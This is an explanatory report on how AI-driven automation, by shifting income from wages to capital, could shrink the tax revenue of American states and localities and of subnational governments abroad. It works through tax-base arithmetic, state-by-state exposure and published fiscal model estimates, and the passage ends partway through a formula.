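# State, Provincial and Local Government Budgets under Rapid AI Automation

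## What do states, provinces and cities live on?

Subnational governments are those below the national level, such as states, provinces, counties, cities and school districts. In the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, they run the schools and most of the police, help pay for health care, and enforce much of the law on business. They fund this largely through taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. They have dealt before with automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do for pay. Artificial intelligence could be harder to deal with because it might take over many kinds of paid work at once, within a few years, and these governments would then need other sources of money for schools and police.

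The tax base is the income, spending or property to which a government applies a tax rate. A state that taxes $200 billion of wages at 5 percent collects $10 billion. If wages fall to $150 billion, it collects $7.5 billion, even with no change in the law. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that pays for work. In the United States it is between half and two thirds, depending on the measure. Most of the rest is capital income, meaning profits, dividends, interest and rents. For tax purposes, capital income also includes gains on assets, such as the profit on a share sold for more than it cost.

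Fiscal capacity is the revenue a government could raise from its own economy at ordinary tax rates, whatever it chooses to raise. It falls when the tax base shrinks. Washington State's personal income per head ranked fifth in the country in 2024, according to Makings (2026) in *Washington's state and local taxes and spending per capita ranked 13th highest*. Its state and local taxes came to $7,813 a person, against a national average of $7,316, but that was only 9.3 percent of personal income, which ranked 29th. Washington therefore has capacity that it does not use, and a poorer state with the same taxes per person would have much less to spare.

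### Where the American money comes from

American state and local governments together took in $4.83 trillion of general revenue in fiscal 2024, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *State and Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*, which tabulates Census Bureau data. Taxes made up 51 percent of that. The federal government sent another 25 percent, charges such as tuition and hospital bills brought in 15 percent, and a mixed remainder supplied 9 percent. ("General revenue" is a term of art. The Tax Policy Center, in *What are the sources of revenue for state and local governments*, explains that it leaves out utilities, state liquor stores, and the trust funds behind public pensions and unemployment benefits.)

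Property taxes raised the most of any tax, at $725 billion. General sales taxes raised $608 billion, individual income taxes $526 billion and corporate income taxes $178 billion. Individual income taxes and all taxes on purchases together made up about 57 percent of tax revenue, but only 29 percent of general revenue. These shares are a rough measure of how much revenue depends directly on households' earning and spending, since some of the taxed income is dividends and some of the purchases are made from savings.

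Federal money supplied 34.2 percent of U.S. state governments' revenue in fiscal 2024, and taxes supplied 46.9 percent, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Where States Get Their Money*. Federal money was the largest source of revenue in 13 states. States' own taxes are mostly taxes on income and spending. In fiscal 2025, personal income tax brought in 33.7 percent of state tax collections and general sales tax 30.9 percent, according to Pew's *How States Raise Their Tax Dollars* (2026). Together with corporate income tax, they account for about 75 percent, according to Pew's *State Tax Revenue Stabilizes but Budget Pressures Persist* (2026).

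Local governments, including cities, counties and school districts, got 71 percent of their tax revenue from property tax and under 5 percent from individual income tax, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*. They also got 30 percent of their general revenue from their states, so even a school district that does not tax wages depends indirectly on the state income tax and is exposed to falling wages. Some local governments tax wages directly. Individual income taxes supplied 37 percent of local tax revenue in Maryland and 23 percent in Ohio, where the municipal tax applies to wages and business profits but not to interest and dividends.

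Federal grants to states and localities exceeded $1 trillion in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Impacts of Federal Grants and Other Funds on State and Local Budgets* (2025), but pandemic relief raised those totals. The federal share of state and local revenue fell from 22 percent in 1977 to 16 percent in 1989, and was 27 percent in 2021 (Tax Policy Center). States cannot set that share, and the federal government, which does, also relies heavily on taxing wages.

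### What it buys

Health care takes the most money, and education employs the most people. The National Association of State Budget Officers (NASBO) estimated in its *2025 State Expenditure Report* that states spent over $3.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, took 30.7 percent of it, and elementary and secondary schools took 18.2 percent. But the federal government pays for much of Medicaid, and schools rank first in states' general funds, which NASBO's *Spring 2026 Fiscal Survey* (2026) describes as the money from states' own taxes and fees that finances most broad services. Schools took 33.9 percent of the $1.2 trillion in general fund spending, Medicaid 20 percent, higher education 9.4 percent and prisons 5.6 percent. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Medicaid Costs Surge Ahead of Federal Policy Changes*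 (2026), which excludes federal support, also ranks Medicaid second to schools in most states.

The general fund is the better guide to how automation would affect state budgets, because a drop in income and sales tax revenue would reduce it first. It was already under pressure for reasons unrelated to AI. NASBO estimates that states' own spending on Medicaid grew 13.2 percent in fiscal 2025, while spending from federal Medicaid funds grew 5.8 percent. The federal budget law of July 2025 will also shift part of the cost of food assistance to the states over several years.

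Much of the money goes to salaries. State and local governments employed 20.3 million people in March 2025. In the Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll Summary Report*, Isaac, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) counted 11.4 million of them in education, 1.2 million in hospitals and 1.0 million in police protection. Payroll for that month was $115.1 billion. Nearly three quarters of these employees work for local governments, so a shortfall in a state's income tax revenue can lead to a hiring freeze in a school district.

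### Oregon, Florida and North Dakota

National averages hide how unlike one another the states are. In Oregon, personal income tax supplied 63.7 percent of the state government's tax revenue in fiscal 2025, the highest share in the country in Pew's figures. Axios' *Oregon relies on income taxes more than any state* (2026) adds the corporate tax and gets 71 percent, and draws the natural inference that Oregon's revenue is more sensitive than other states' to swings in wages, investment income and profits. (Axios also has Oregon raising 20 percent from sales tax, which is odd for a state without a general sales tax. The Census Bureau files Oregon's corporate activity tax, a levy on businesses that began in 2020, under general sales.)

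Florida has no personal income tax. General sales tax supplied 62.9 percent of its state tax revenue, the highest share in the country. Texas has a similar tax structure, and the state Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Revenue Totaled $4.2 Billion in June* (2026) gives sales tax as 58 percent of tax collections. Residents pay sales tax out of what they earn, so a fall in wages would reduce Florida's revenue too. The link is weaker than in Oregon because retirees spend pensions and savings, and tourists spend wages earned in other states.

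North Dakota's largest source of tax revenue is the severance tax, which producers pay on the oil, gas and coal they extract. Personal income tax brings in only 7.7 percent of the state's tax revenue. Alaska and New Mexico also get more from severance taxes than from any other tax. Losing office jobs would barely affect severance tax revenue, but an oil slump would reduce it. Pew found that severance collections in the main energy states had generally declined over the two years to the end of 2025.

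The differences between states narrow somewhat when local taxes are included, as they are in the table. Including them makes the comparison fairer because states and localities divide their duties differently from place to place. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) gives the example of public assistance, which is a state responsibility in some places and a local one in others.

| Share of state and local tax revenue, fiscal 2024 (percent) | United States | Oregon | Florida | North Dakota |
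|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income | 21 | 34 | 0 | 5 |
| Corporate income | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| General sales | 25 | 5 | 37 | 22 |
| Sales taxes on particular goods | 10 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Property | 29 | 31 | 37 | 17 |
| Other, including severance | 7 | 11 | 8 | 44 |

The shares are calculated from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's dollar figures, and some columns do not add to 100 because of rounding. Oregon's state and local governments together rely much less on individual income tax than the state-only figure suggests, because the state's cities and schools collect property tax much as Florida's do. Reliance on property tax varies widely among other states. It supplied 37.2 percent of all state and local general revenue in New Hampshire and 5.6 percent in New Mexico, according to the institute's *State and Local Property Tax Revenue, by State, 2024*.

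### Who gets the payroll tax?

Payroll taxes, which governments collect on wages from employers or workers, are mostly federal in the United States, where Social Security and Medicare taxes go to the national government. *United States Federal State and Local Government Revenue*, a private compilation, projects federal social insurance taxes of about $1,850 billion for fiscal 2026, against about $143 billion for all states and localities. These are projections from a secondary source, but the federal total is about thirteen times the state and local total, so errors in them would probably matter little.

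State payroll taxes mainly fund unemployment insurance. Employers pay them on each worker's wages up to a cap, and the money goes into a trust fund for benefits. The Tax Foundation (2026), a research group that compares state tax systems, ranks unemployment insurance taxes separately from income, sales, corporate and property taxes, which suggests that employers notice them. The money does not fund schools, and the figures above exclude it because general revenue does not include the trust funds.

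State income tax is easily confused with payroll tax because employers withhold it from paychecks. Legally, it is a tax on a person's income, which in most states includes interest, dividends and capital gains as well as wages. If payrolls in Oregon shrank, the state would collect less income tax through withholding, while the shortfall in Social Security would be a federal problem.

### Other federations

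In Australia, the national government collects the income tax, and the states collect payroll tax from employers whose wage bill passes a threshold. Victoria's payroll tax raised A$10.27 billion in 2024-25, according to State Revenue Office Victoria's *Payroll tax revenue*. That is about 26 percent of the A$39.6 billion in total state tax that the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Taxation Revenue, Australia* (2026) gives for Victoria. Victoria's payroll tax receipts have grown every year since 2000-01 except 2019-20, when the pandemic arrived and they fell 6 percent. The tax falls only on wages, and no American state has such a tax on anything like that scale.

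An Australian state also has less to lose from a fall in its own taxes, because it raises less tax. The national government collected about 80 percent of all Australian tax in 2024-25, and the states collected about 17 percent. National payments make up for the states' smaller share. The Australian Government's *Final Budget Outcome* shows that these payments include each state's entitlement to the goods and services tax, a national tax on consumption.

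Canada falls between the two. Its provinces have their own income taxes, as most American states do, and five of them (Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, Manitoba, and Newfoundland and Labrador) also charge employers a payroll tax, in most cases named for health care.

Germany's constitution requires the levels of government to share the biggest taxes. The federal government and the states each take 42.5 percent of the income tax on wages, and municipalities take 15 percent. The federal government and the states split corporation tax evenly, and all three levels share the value-added tax, a tax on consumption. No German state can set its own income tax rate, so each has little room to respond alone to a bad year. But if income moved from wages to company profits, the states would automatically receive half of whatever corporation tax the country collected.

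### Why a state is not a small country

A national government with its own currency can borrow through a long slump, and its central bank can create money to buy the debt. States, provinces and cities can't create money, and American states can do little borrowing to get through a slump. Nearly all of them have a balanced-budget rule, a legal duty to match planned spending to expected revenue. Thirty states budget every year and 20 mainly every two years, according to NASBO. States borrow for roads and buildings, but bonds covered only 1.4 percent of state spending in fiscal 2025.

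The adjustment therefore comes quickly, through service cuts and higher tax rates. Pluribus News' *More states cut spending, raised taxes to address budget pressures* reports a survey of state budget directors in which about half the states had cut spending to balance their budgets in a single fiscal year, up from 12 the year before, and 12 had raised taxes or fees, up from four. This happened without a recession. Canadian provinces and Australian states have more latitude because they may borrow to cover running costs, and several do, but they borrow in a currency they do not issue.

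A nation can also control its borders, but an American state cannot stop residents from moving to Florida, which has no income tax, or companies from opening their next office in Texas. It also cannot charge customs duties on goods that come in. Profits move even more easily, because a company can shift them on paper without moving its staff or buildings.

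## What happens to revenue when income moves from wages to capital?

Suppose software takes over some of a state's paid work, and every dollar that workers lose turns up as profit. The state's economy is as large as before, but its revenue changes, because states seldom collect the same amount from a dollar of profit as from a dollar of wages. A simple equation gives the size of the change:

R = aW + bK

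Here R is revenue, W is wages and K is the capital income that the state's economy produces. The letters a and b are the effective rates on wages and capital income, or what the state actually collects per dollar of each from all its taxes together. For example, if income tax takes 4 percent of wages once deductions are counted, and households spend a third of their pay on goods with a 6 percent sales tax, the sales tax adds 2 percent and a is 6 percent. If a 5 percent tax reaches only two fifths of capital income, because the rest goes to people and funds that the state can't tax, b is 2 percent.

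(Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, and Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, give taxes on consumption a term of their own. Folding them into a and b is cruder, but it keeps the sums short.)

Now call output Y and the labor share s. Wages are sY and capital income is (1 − s)Y. If the labor share falls by d while output and the rates stay the same, wages drop by dY, capital income rises by dY, and

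change in revenue = −dY(a − b)

If a and b were equal, the split of income between wages and capital would not affect the state's revenue. The table gives an example with $500 billion of output and a labor share that falls from 60 to 50 percent.

| Billions of dollars | Labor share 60 percent | Labor share 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 300 | 250 |
| Capital income | 200 | 250 |
| Revenue at 6 percent on wages and 2 percent on capital income | 22 | 20 |
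| Revenue at 6 percent on wages and 7 percent on capital income | 32 | 32.5 |

Suppose a state's output stays at $500 billion while wages fall from $300 billion to $250 billion and capital income rises by the same amount. If the state collects 6 percent of wages and 2 percent of capital income, it loses $2 billion, or 9 percent of its revenue. Output would have to grow 10 percent, to $550 billion, to bring revenue back to $22 billion, and wages would still be only $275 billion. If the state instead collects 7 percent of capital income, it gains half a billion dollars. A state can reach that rate if it has steep income tax brackets, taxes gains on shares like any other income, and is home to many of the people who own the shares.

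The example's ten-point drop in the labor share is about as large as the American decline over three decades, from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The example puts that change into one step and leaves out the growth that came with it. In the harshest of five scenarios in the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City’s Fiscal Future* (2026), the national labor share falls 1.5 points by 2030. With wages taxed at 6 percent and capital income at 2 percent, that would cost the example state $300 million, or 1.4 percent of its revenue.

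Wages can rise even as the labor share falls. If output in the example grew 30 percent, wages would rise to $325 billion and revenue to $26 billion, even with the labor share at 50 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages. In the main version of Bastani and colleagues' model, wages and tax receipts both rise, but receipts grow more slowly than the economy. The Yale Budget Lab finds the same drag on federal revenue. It projects that rapid AI growth would add about twice as much revenue if the labor share held steady as it would if the share fell, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

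### What one lost job costs

The equation leaves out timing, which matters to a government that has to balance its budget every year. For example, a worker who earns $80,000 in a state that exempts the first $20,000 of income and taxes the rest at 6 percent owes $3,600 a year. The employer withholds this from paychecks at $300 a month.

The employer lets the worker go at the end of June. From July the state collects $300 less in withholding each month, so by December it is $1,800 short. The worker then files a tax return showing only $40,000 of pay, on which the tax is $1,200. The state has withheld $1,800, so it refunds $600 in the spring. Lost wages should therefore show up first in withholding, which the Tax Policy Center tracks separately from the estimated payments that people with investment income make. Severance pay would delay the drop for a while.

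Sales tax revenue falls later and by less. The household can draw on savings, and perhaps a second earner's income, and it keeps paying for housing and medical care, which mostly carry no sales tax. If it cuts its taxable purchases by $6,000 a year, a 6 percent sales tax brings in $360 less.

Property tax revenue doesn't change at first, because the owner owes the tax regardless of income, whether the owner is the worker or a landlord. It changes only if so many people lose income that house prices fall, and then only after assessments catch up. Even then, a city can often raise the rate to collect the same total. Taxes on offices respond in a similar way, but more slowly because leases run for years. Manhattan's office market shows no sign of trouble so far, with new leasing up 32.3 percent in 2025, according to the New York City Comptroller.

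Most people who lose a job find another one. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, bases much of its case on this, arguing that workers displaced by AI are unlikely to leave the labor market for good. But the new job may pay less. If our worker takes a new job at $60,000, the state collects $2,400 a year instead of $3,600. The tax falls by a third while pay falls by a quarter, because all of the lost pay was taxable and some of the remaining pay is not.

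For the same reason, the revenue a state loses from a given cut in payroll depends on how employers make the cut. Suppose they cut $80,000. If they lay off one worker who earns that much, the state loses $3,600. If they reduce the pay of a hundred workers by $800 each, it loses $4,800, even though employment figures don't fall. If they leave two $40,000 starter jobs unfilled, it loses only $2,400.

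That last figure is misleading, since people in starter jobs get raises. If both would eventually have earned $80,000, the state would by then be losing $7,200 a year. This loss is also the hardest to notice, because nobody files for unemployment benefits over a job that was never offered. There are signs of something like it. The New York City Comptroller reports that a pullback in entry-level jobs has hit recent college graduates particularly hard, especially in the city, and that their unemployment rate has risen relative to those of older graduates and young people without degrees. AI may not be responsible, and the Tax Foundation considers the case for it as the main driver weak.

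The other two cases mostly don't raise state spending, but the layoff can, because a family without a paycheck may need Medicaid. Bastani and colleagues assume that automation moves tasks and income to capital while everyone stays employed. Unemployment would therefore add to the deficits they calculate.

### Where the profit goes

States tax wages where the work takes place, so a software engineer who lives in Connecticut and works in New York owes New York tax on the pay. States tax residents on all their income but nonresidents only on income from sources in the state (Noonan and Caito, 2024, *Taxing the Untouchable*). Dividends, interest and gains on shares usually count as coming from the owner's home state, so usually only that state can tax them. California's statute, for example, excludes nonresidents' income from stocks and bonds unless the property has acquired a "business situs"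 in the state.

One New York case illustrates both rules. Adams, an employee who lived in Connecticut, received company stock as part of his pay. New York could tax the stock as it vested, in proportion to his work in the state. It also wanted to tax the dividends the shares later paid, but an administrative law judge ruled that it could not, because once Adams owned the stock, the income from it was part of Connecticut's tax base. California also treats vested stock as wages (CalMatters, 2026), which matters a lot because the state has so many technology companies.

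When a company replaces workers with software, the state where they worked loses wages it could tax in full and can tax only the part of the resulting profit within its reach. That part can be very small if the company is listed. Using Federal Reserve data, Rosenthal and Mucciolo found in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2024) that foreign investors held 42 percent of American corporate stock at the end of 2022, American retirement accounts 27 percent and taxable accounts 27 percent. Taxable accounts had held 79 percent in 1965.

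Suppose, with those shares, that $100 of wages becomes corporate profit. A state with a flat 5 percent income tax collected $5 on the wages. If it also has a 7 percent corporation tax, and apportionment, the rule that divides a company's taxable profit among the states where it does business, assigns it 2 percent of the profit, it collects 14 cents. If the company then pays out the whole $100 as dividends, $27 reaches taxable accounts. If the state's residents receive 2 percent of that, or 54 cents, they pay less than 3 cents in income tax on it. The state's revenue falls from $5 to about 17 cents.

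This is the worst case, but other states can tax the remaining 98 percent of the profit, and our state can tax 2 percent of the profit from jobs automated elsewhere. If automation affected every state in proportion to its size, these shares would add up, and a state with a 7 percent corporation tax and a 5 percent income tax might not lose any revenue on paper. A state loses badly when the job losses are concentrated there but the customers and shareholders are spread across the country and abroad. The effect is also different for a locally owned business. If a dentist in Ohio replaces a receptionist with software and keeps the savings, Ohio taxes the dentist on them.

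Corporate tax receipts fell from 3.6 percent of American GDP in 1965 to 1.7 percent in 2022. Rosenthal and Mucciolo attribute the fall partly to more businesses passing their profits straight to their owners, and also to lower rates and the shifting of profits abroad. Foreign shareholders mostly escape both federal and state tax on their gains. Retirement accounts pay no tax while their investments grow. A state may tax the money when a retiree withdraws it, perhaps decades later, but a 1996 federal law bars states from taxing the retirement income of people who have moved away. Bastani and colleagues find that whole countries lose revenue in a similar way. When foreign investors supply the extra capital, the income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and, where countries tax by residence, the tax on capital as well.

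When a company keeps its profit, the owner's income tax on it is delayed even longer. The retained profit tends to raise the share price, but the tax code does not count that gain as income until the owner sells, as ITEP explains. The owner may never sell, or may move to another state first. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Taxation of Nonresidents and Individuals Who Change Residency* (2024) generally assigns such gains to the state where the seller lives at the time of sale. A founder who builds a company in San Francisco for fifteen years and moves to Texas before selling would therefore generally owe California no income tax on the gain.

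Some states have begun taxing former residents and other nonresidents when they sell shares in a company. Craig Welch founded a company in Massachusetts, moved away, and soon afterwards, in June 2015, sold his shares for about $4 million. The state's Appellate Tax Board ruled that the gain was taxable because it was a reward for his work there. Noonan and Caito, who represent taxpayers, think the board was wrong, since Welch held the stock as a founder and not as pay. The case was on appeal when they wrote. Ohio has gone further by statute, taxing nonresidents who sell a stake in a company if they owned at least 20 percent of it within the previous three years. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the law could not be applied to one passive investor, because a state "may not tax value earned outside its borders", but in 2024 the tax commissioner applied it to the founders of a skincare company.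 Both disputes concern people with large stakes in one firm, and neither approach would help a state collect from the millions of small shareholders, pension funds and foreigners who own most of a listed company.

A company that saves $100 on wages and spends it on servers may have no extra profit to tax that year, because the federal budget law of July 2025 lets businesses deduct the full cost of most equipment at once. The company pays the tax in later years, when it has no deduction left to take, unless it keeps buying equipment. Many states use the federal definition of profit, so federal deductions reduce state revenue too. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Sound State Revenue Choices Essential to Counteract Harmful Policies and Build Forward* urges states to stop copying the costliest of the new federal tax breaks, and says about a dozen have done so.

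Local governments can tax the servers located within their borders. Loudoun County, Virginia, cut the tax burden on its residents in 2025 partly thanks to its data centers, according to Fortune (2026). But the servers that replace an insurance clerk in Hartford may well be in Loudoun County, where Hartford can't tax them.

For these reasons, the 2 percent rate in the worked example looks too high for the extra profit from AI. It is an average over all the capital income in a state, including local rent and the earnings of local firms, which are fairly easy to tax. AI profit is probably harder for the state to tax. If the state could collect only 0.5 percent of the additional $50 billion of capital income, its revenue would fall from $22 billion to $19.25 billion, a loss of $2.75 billion.

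### Which states stand to lose most

A state is in trouble if AI could take many of its jobs and it relies heavily on taxing wages. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Tufts University's Digital Planet research center, ranks states by the share of jobs they could lose. In its median case, the United States loses 9.3 million jobs within two to five years, along with $757 billion in annual income, or about 7.5 percent of all wages and salaries. The District of Columbia stands to lose the largest share of its jobs, 11.3 percent, followed by Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland, Washington and Colorado. Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana have the lowest shares. California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois lose the most jobs in total because they are big.

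The ranking looks rather different once state taxes are considered. Massachusetts is badly placed on both counts, with a flat 5 percent tax on most wages and, according to Digital Planet, $25 billion of its residents' income at risk. If all of that income disappeared and nobody found other work, the state would lose up to $1.25 billion a year in income tax. It would recover some of this through its extra 4 percent tax on income above about $1 million, provided the new profits went to Massachusetts residents.

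In Maryland, both the state and its counties are exposed because both rely partly on income tax. The state has already had a small loss unrelated to AI. In March 2025 its Board of Revenue Estimates cut its income tax forecast by $350 million over two fiscal years, mainly because of federal job cuts, according to Conduit Street's *Moody's* (2025), published by the state's association of counties. The board cut its total revenue forecast by only $280 million, so other revenue must have been doing slightly better than expected. Maryland would also lose income tax if its residents lost office jobs in Washington, D.C., because Congress forbids the District to tax commuters' pay and the tax goes to Maryland instead.

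Washington State has a similar share of vulnerable jobs but no broad tax on wages, so it would lose revenue later, through its sales tax. It does tax large gains on stock, which gives it at least one way to collect revenue from capital income. Texas and Florida have no personal income tax, so they don't tax wages either, and they collect nothing directly from residents who get rich on AI shares. California has both the vulnerable jobs and the shareholders, and it has come to depend on revenue from the AI boom.

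Oregon is not among Digital Planet's top six states, but it might still lose a larger share of its tax revenue than some of them. If personal income tax collections fell 5 percent in each state, Oregon would lose about 3.2 percent of its state tax revenue and North Dakota about 0.4 percent.

These tax mixes are changing. Georgia has approved cuts that could remove about a third of its income tax by 2034, and South Carolina has passed a law meant to phase its income tax out, at an eventual cost of nearly 45 percent of its current general fund, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. A state without an income tax loses less revenue when wages fall, but if income moves from wages to capital, it also lacks the main way of taxing its residents' dividends and capital gains.

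I think the job rankings are decent evidence of which places employ people whose work AI can do, but poor evidence of how many of those people will lose their jobs.

Exposure scores compare an occupation's tasks with what AI can handle. Digital Planet also estimates how much of that exposure turns into job loss, which is uncertain because it depends on how fast employers adopt AI. The estimated losses range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million jobs, and from 2 to 15 percent of wage income. Digital Planet left out any new jobs that AI creates because it found the evidence on them too thin, so these figures are gross losses, while a state's revenue depends on the net change.

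Some evidence suggests that places diverge as the rankings imply. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and found larger falls in employment and wages where more firms had adopted AI. This comparison can't show whether the country as a whole gained or lost jobs, since a zone can fall behind its neighbors while both are growing. Huang also used a model to estimate the national effect, and found that each additional firm per thousand that adopts AI changes the share of people in work by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves.

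## How large is the gap in published estimates, and would growth fill it?

In the worked example, a state lost 9 percent of its revenue when the labor share fell by ten points, and its economy had to grow 10 percent to make up the loss. Whether automation would bring that much growth depends on what it does to wages, investment and demand across the economy. Economists have modeled this for the European Union and the United States. Some find a larger deficit, while ITIF finds little danger to the tax base. Much of the difference comes from what they compare revenue with. Tax revenue can rise in dollars every year and still grow more slowly than the economy or the cost of schools and hospitals.

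### A larger economy with a larger deficit

Bastani and colleagues fitted their model to 2023 national accounts and tax data for the EU's 27 members. The model divides the economy into a private market and tax-funded public services (administration, defense, education, health care and social work). In the model, machines already do about 54 percent of tasks in the private market and 22 percent in public services. In the main scenario, AI raises the private share by 5 percentage points and the public share by 2.5. A task initially costs 20 percent less when a machine takes it over from a worker.

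The scenario is meant as an illustration, not a forecast. The labor share of companies worldwide fell by about five points between 1975 and 2012, so a change of that size would be large over a few years but ordinary over several decades. The 20 percent saving is less certain. It is based on experiments in which AI helped people do their work, and Bastani and colleagues assume that AI would save a similar amount when working alone.

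In this scenario output grows 12 percent, wages rise 2.8 percent and capital income rises 23 percent. Tax receipts also grow, but the primary deficit, which excludes interest on past debt, still rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added (the economy's output before taxes on purchases). That is about two thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070.

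Nearly all of the rise in the deficit comes from the tax base. European governments collect about 37 percent of labor income and 19.6 percent of capital income, so every euro that moves from wages to capital costs them 17.4 cents. Automation on this scale moves about 4.5 percent of value added, so the revenue formula gives a loss of about 0.79 points (17.4 percent of 4.5). The deficit rises more where the two tax rates are further apart. It rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points.

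Casas and Torres (2024) had already found the revenue half of this result, according to Bastani and colleagues. In the 2024 model, tax receipts fall as a share of output as automation advances, because the new technology replaces the inputs that bear much of the tax burden, chiefly labor. Casas and Torres did not model how automation affects the cost of public services.

### Why the same lesson costs more

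The rest of the increase, 0.09 points before rounding, comes from Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol expected city budgets to keep rising because schools and hospitals cannot easily become more productive. A teacher can give one class one lesson in an hour, much as a teacher could fifty years ago. If a nearby factory doubles its output per worker and raises pay, the school must raise pay too or lose the teacher. The lesson then costs more relative to the factory's goods, although the lesson is the same.

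In the EU model, the 2.8 percent rise in wages makes a unit of public services 1.5 percent more expensive relative to private goods. The increase is smaller than the wage rise because machines do part of the work. People cut back on public services only a little when the cost rises, so spending on them rises as a share of the economy, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Across the nine scenarios that Bastani and colleagues compare, the tax base accounts for 83 to 95 percent of the increase in the deficit.

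Cost disease has very little effect in this model, though people often blame it for the cost of government. One reason is that the model assumes people whose incomes rise 10 percent want 10 percent more public services, which may understate demand. Americans have historically spent a growing share of their income on health care as they got richer, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the spending side of the budget would matter more if demand for public services grew the same way.

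In this model, automating public services faster does not shrink the deficit, at least when services grow with demand. The deficit rises 0.83 points if machines take over no extra public tasks and 0.92 points if they take over as many as in the private market. Services become cheaper, but wages stay where they were and all the additional income goes to lightly taxed capital. If AI instead helps public workers without replacing them, for instance by preparing a teacher's lessons, services become cheaper, no income leaves the wage base, and the deficit shrinks.

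### Growth pays for some of what people want

All these results assume that governments provide more schooling and health care as people get richer. Bastani and colleagues also run the opposite case, in which governments provide the same services as before. Output then grows 14 percent and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. The tax base still shrinks relative to the economy, which adds 0.91 points to the deficit, but public services cost less as a share of the economy, which cuts it by 2.45 points.

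Growth fills the gap if voters accept that private consumption rises 17 percent while schools and hospitals stay as they are, which seems a lot to ask. Alternatively, public services could grow 7.3 percent in the main scenario without widening the deficit, but people would want 11.3 percent more. On these numbers, growth pays for about two thirds of the extra services it leads people to want. For the rest, a government has to raise taxes, charge fees or provide less than people want.

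Letting cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy could close the remaining gap. These benefits equal 17.6 percent of value added in the EU, and that share would fall by 1.5 to 2 percentage points if pensions and other benefits rose only with prices or wages. The saving would exceed the whole increase in the deficit, but pensioners would fall behind people who own capital. The estimate assumes that automation doesn't put more people on benefits.

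### What the American estimates add

The Yale Budget Lab estimates that federal revenue in 2030 would barely change if AI adds only slightly to growth, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. If the economy grows 3.3 percent a year and the labor share falls, revenue would be $216 billion higher that year. Even that would cover only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit the Congressional Budget Office expects in 2030.

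The $2.2 trillion deficit is unrelated to automation, and on Yale's figures AI leaves the federal government with more money than it would otherwise have. The falling labor share reduces that gain because the top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, but 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-held investments.

Spending could use up what remains of the gains from AI. Gimbel of the Budget Lab argued to Fortune (2026) that any account of those gains should include the cost of supporting workers who lose their jobs. According to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, job losses might not raise federal spending automatically, but they would surely put pressure on lawmakers to help. States have less choice, because layoffs put more people on Medicaid.

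Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, simulated harsher conditions for the federal budget. In one transition, AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce, and in a hypothetical one, it replaces all human labor. Their four scenarios vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI can charge a monopoly price for it or have to sell it at about what it costs to run.

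The price of AI determines who gets the money that once went to wages. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $60,000 and AI can do the work for $2,000 in computing costs. If one company controls the AI, it can charge nearly $60,000, and most of the wage becomes its profit. The government can still tax that profit, but Price and Suresh estimate that the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If many companies sell equally good AI, its price falls toward $2,000, and competing insurers pass the saving on to customers through lower premiums, leaving hardly any profit to tax. If this happened in many industries, overall prices and tax receipts could fall even if the economy produced as much as before.

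Price and Suresh conclude that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on labor in either case, unless Congress raised the corporate rate substantially. They also find that even if displaced workers get new jobs at similar pay, the shock to the federal budget is equivalent to a recession. This complicates ITIF's argument that there is little cause for alarm because workers will find other jobs, but it doesn't refute it, because a recession is temporary, unlike a permanent fall in labor's share of income.

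The federal government's estimated exposure depends partly on which taxes count as taxes on labor. Price and Suresh say that 84 percent of federal revenue came from individual and payroll taxes in 2024, and treat both as taxes on labor income. But people also pay individual income tax on dividends and capital gains. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, puts the share of federal revenue that comes from taxes on labor at about two thirds. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts it at about three quarters and notes that states rely much more on sales taxes. RAND expects the greatest damage if AI replaces the best-paid tenth of workers, including software developers and financial professionals, because they pay so much of the tax.

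A federal shortfall would add to states' own shortfalls, because about a third of state revenue comes from the federal government. Price and Suresh mention states only in passing, saying that if households lose pay and buy less, businesses suffer and both federal and state revenue fall further.

### Would the labor share have to collapse?

ITIF estimates that the labor share would have to fall by about five points in a single year, from 57 to 52 percent, for U.S. tax revenue to drop below the previous year's level. By its count, the labor share has fallen by an average of about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure in the last section fell by nearer 0.3 points a year from 1987 to 2019. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the labor share would have to fall to roughly 21 percent, which ITIF considers close to implausible.

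The calculation is easy to redo. ITIF subtracts 17 cents of revenue for each dollar of labor income lost, and total revenue is also about 17 percent of GDP. With the two rates equal, revenue stays level from one year to the next when the labor share falls by

g / (1 + g)

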